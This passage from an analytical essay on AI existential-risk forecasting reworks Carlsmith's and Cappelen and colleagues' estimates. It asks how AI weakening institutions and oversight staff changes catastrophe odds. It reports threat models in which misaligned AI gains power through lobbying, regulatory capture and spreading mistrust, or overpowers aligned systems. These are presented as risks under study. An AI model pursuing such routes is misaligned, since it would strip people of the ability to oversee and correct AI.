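Carlsmith's premises show how much the estimate depends on imagining the earlier steps properly. Suppose institutions are equally likely to turn out strong or weak. If they are strong, the chance of a trillion dollars of damage is 40%, and the chance that the damage then grows into a total loss of human power is 20%. If they are weak, the chances are 90% and 60%. These average to Carlsmith's estimates of 65% and 40%.

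A world that has already suffered the damage probably has weak institutions, so the probability of the next step should be about 48% rather than 40%. This raises the final estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%. The correction would be the same whether AI or something else had weakened the institutions.

If Carlsmith's averages were too optimistic about institutions, the change would be larger. Raising both averages by ten percentage points gives 7.4%. Even if institutions were certain to fail at both steps, his estimate would reach only about 20%, because his first three premises together have a probability of about 21%. So the link can raise his estimate at most about fourfold through these two steps.

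His own uncertainty is much larger than most of these changes. When he used optimistic and then pessimistic figures for all six premises, the result varied from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling from a range for each premise gave a narrower spread, but he points out that this misses some of the correlations between the premises.

Cappelen and colleagues give five sets of figures for imaginary forecasters. The last column below, which isn't theirs, shows the result if AI halves the chance that the ban and oversight layers work.

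| Forecaster | Science too hard | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe | Ban and oversight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 14.1% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 61.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 73.1% |

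("Cultural plateau" is their name for a ban.) The moderate optimist's estimate more than doubles, because two of the layers now fail 75% of the time instead of 50%. The pessimist's estimate changes little in proportion, and so would Soares's. The strong optimist's rises thirtyfold but is still tiny. The forecasters' estimates differ from each other by far more than the link changes any of them, except perhaps the strong optimist's.

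Halving is an arbitrary choice, and AI may not weaken the two layers equally. A ban has to come before AI is extremely powerful, so the officials deciding on it would face weaker systems than the people who later oversee AI. If AI halves only the oversight layer's chance of success, the moderate optimist's estimate rises to 9.4%.

AI could make a ban harder or easier. Cappelen and colleagues describe "points of no return", at which people have built AI so deeply into their lives and economies that they can't easily stop developing it. This could happen even if nobody's judgement got worse. But in one of their routes to a ban, AI systems themselves persuade people to stop the research. If AI raised each of these two layers' chance of working from 50% to 75%, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall to 1.6%.

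Capable AI might also protect people in a way that the four layers leave out. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Leonard Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound, because people might survive in some way that isn't on the list. They are willing to add a fifth possibility, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If this worked half the time, it would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to about 3.1%.

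But the fifth layer matters only after alignment has failed for at least some extremely powerful systems, and the same difficulty may have affected the systems meant to restrain them. The layer's chance of success, given that failure, could be much lower than a forecaster would guess from today's well-behaved models. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that making systems safe may leave them less capable, and that misaligned systems may be able to destroy humanity fairly easily even when aligned ones are present.

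### Small effects over many generations

An estimate covering thousands of years has to allow for many generations of AI, so even a small link can matter. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that institutions fail to prevent. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over ten generations is 65%.

If reliance on AI makes institutions slightly worse, so that the chance rises by one percentage point per generation, from 10% to 19%, the total becomes 79%. If it makes them slightly better and the chance falls by one point per generation, from 10% to 1%, the total is 43%. A one-point difference between two consecutive generations would be hard to detect.

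*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that several AI risks could compound in this way until they cause a catastrophe, without a single decisive event. That makes slow institutional decline more important than it looks in an estimate for one year or one model. The estimate also depends on whether people can repair the damage between generations, for example by retraining inspectors.

Correlation raises the risk of a single catastrophe that requires several steps to go wrong, but it lowers the total risk across repeated chances of catastrophe. If the ten generations share exactly the same weakness, so that either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, the total risk is only 10%, because a world that gets through the first generation will get through the rest. Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that small risks accumulate when they aren't perfectly correlated.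 A forecaster therefore can't raise her total every time she finds a correlation.

They also expect progress in safety to be sometimes ahead of progress in dangerous abilities and sometimes behind it. Oversight could then be adequate in most years but fail for a short period after a new ability appears, before anyone knows how to check it. An average failure rate would hide those periods, just as the averages in the worked example hid the danger at high capability.

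### Counting the same difficulty twice

A forecaster who becomes convinced that AI weakens its overseers may want to raise her catastrophe estimate, but the estimate may already include some of this effect. Carlsmith's list of ways misaligned systems could gain power includes lobbying, regulatory capture, and weakening institutions by spreading confusion and mistrust. He presumably considered these when he gave a 40% chance that damage from such systems would grow into a total loss of human power. He also expected people to have better defences by then, some of them using AI, so his figure probably includes some help from AI too.

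That list is about systems acting against people. It doesn't cover inspectors who forget how to check a model's work, or a company that uses an obedient model to overwhelm an agency. Carlsmith also told Soares he thought the difficulty of alignment and the quality of society's response were mostly uncorrelated, which suggests he added little to his estimate for effects like these. A reader who disagrees has some reason to raise the estimate to account for them, but not for the lobbying he already counted.

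*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates the mistake of counting the same evidence twice with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man checks a newspaper story by buying another copy of the same newspaper. Two newspapers that relied on one news agency would be better evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but worse than two independent reports. Arguments about AI and institutions often partly overlap in the same way. For example, much of the lobbying in "AI helps companies lobby" would work through the persuasion in "AI is persuasive", so together the two claims justify a smaller adjustment than the sum of two separate ones.

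In the worked example, the correct chance of institutional failure given a misaligned system was 60%, which already included everything AI does to institutions. If the forecaster raised it to 70% after reading about automation bias, her catastrophe estimate would be 28% instead of 24%.

Relative decline makes double counting especially likely. Suppose the failure rate at high capability is 70% rather than 30% for two reasons: the systems are harder to check, which adds 30 points, and staff have lost skill, which adds ten. A forecaster who has already considered how hard such systems are to check will start with a failure rate of 60%, which gives a total risk of 21%. She should add only the ten points for lost skill, which raises the failure rate to 70% and the total risk to 24%. If she instead adds all 40 points because "AI weakens institutions", the failure rate rises to 100% and the total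 risk to 33%.

Nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from AI systems being harder to oversee and how much from weaker oversight staff, and the two aren't easy to separate. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the difficulties of alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in conflict with people would be both hard to align and hard to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) combines both causes in a "capability-control gap", which is what AI systems can do minus people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens if AI improves or regulators get worse, even if the other stays the same.

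This is a convenient way to describe the problem, but it doesn't give a forecaster a number. Sienicki and Sienicki say neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also say a wider gap doesn't by itself mean control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

### Why a correlation can't settle the cause

Suppose researchers found that institutions fail 30% of the time with moderately capable AI and 70% of the time with highly capable AI. A direct link could explain this, but so could a common cause. If competition had always been mild when AI was moderately capable and intense when it was highly capable, competition alone could explain both failure rates.

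For a simple forecast, it may not matter whether competition or capable AI causes the institutional failures. As long as capability and competition rise together, the estimate in the worked example is 24% either way. The cause matters once somebody proposes to change only one of them. Suppose a treaty ends the competition after AI has become highly capable, and 60% of systems are still misaligned. If competition caused the failures, the failure rate falls back to 30% and the risk falls from 42% to 18%. If capable AI caused them, the risk stays at 42%.

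The benefit of pressing the imaginary button that removes AI's effect on its overseers also depends on why the failure rate is higher. Pressing it cuts the risk in the example from 24% to 12% if AI is the whole reason, but leaves the risk at 24% if the race is the whole reason.

Causation could also run the other way. Weak safety teams and lax regulators let companies train their systems carelessly, which makes misaligned systems more common. The two failures would then occur together even if AI had no effect on anyone's competence.

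The lack of a correlation wouldn't prove that there is no link, either. More capable AI might make an agency's staff worse at their jobs while also frightening the government into doubling the agency's budget. If the two effects cancelled out, the failure rate would stay the same, and researchers might wrongly conclude that reliance on AI was harmless. The agency would fail more often once the government lost interest and cut the budget.

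### Making the link visible in an estimate

Neither Carlsmith nor Cappelen and colleagues give the direct link a separate probability. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw it as arrows without numbers, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction. Shah does guess 0.1% for AI persuasion, but that figure leaves out most of persuasion's effect on how well society coordinates.

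A forecaster could make her view of the link clear by publishing two probabilities that institutions fail given a misaligned system, one for the future she expects and one for the same future with the button pressed. In the worked example, these are 60% and 30% if AI is the whole reason for the higher failure rate. Someone who expects AI to strengthen institutions might give 15% and 30%, and someone who attributes the whole increase to the race would give 60% for both. If the forecaster who blames AI and the one who blames the race published only their final estimates, both would give 24%, and nobody could tell that they disagreed.
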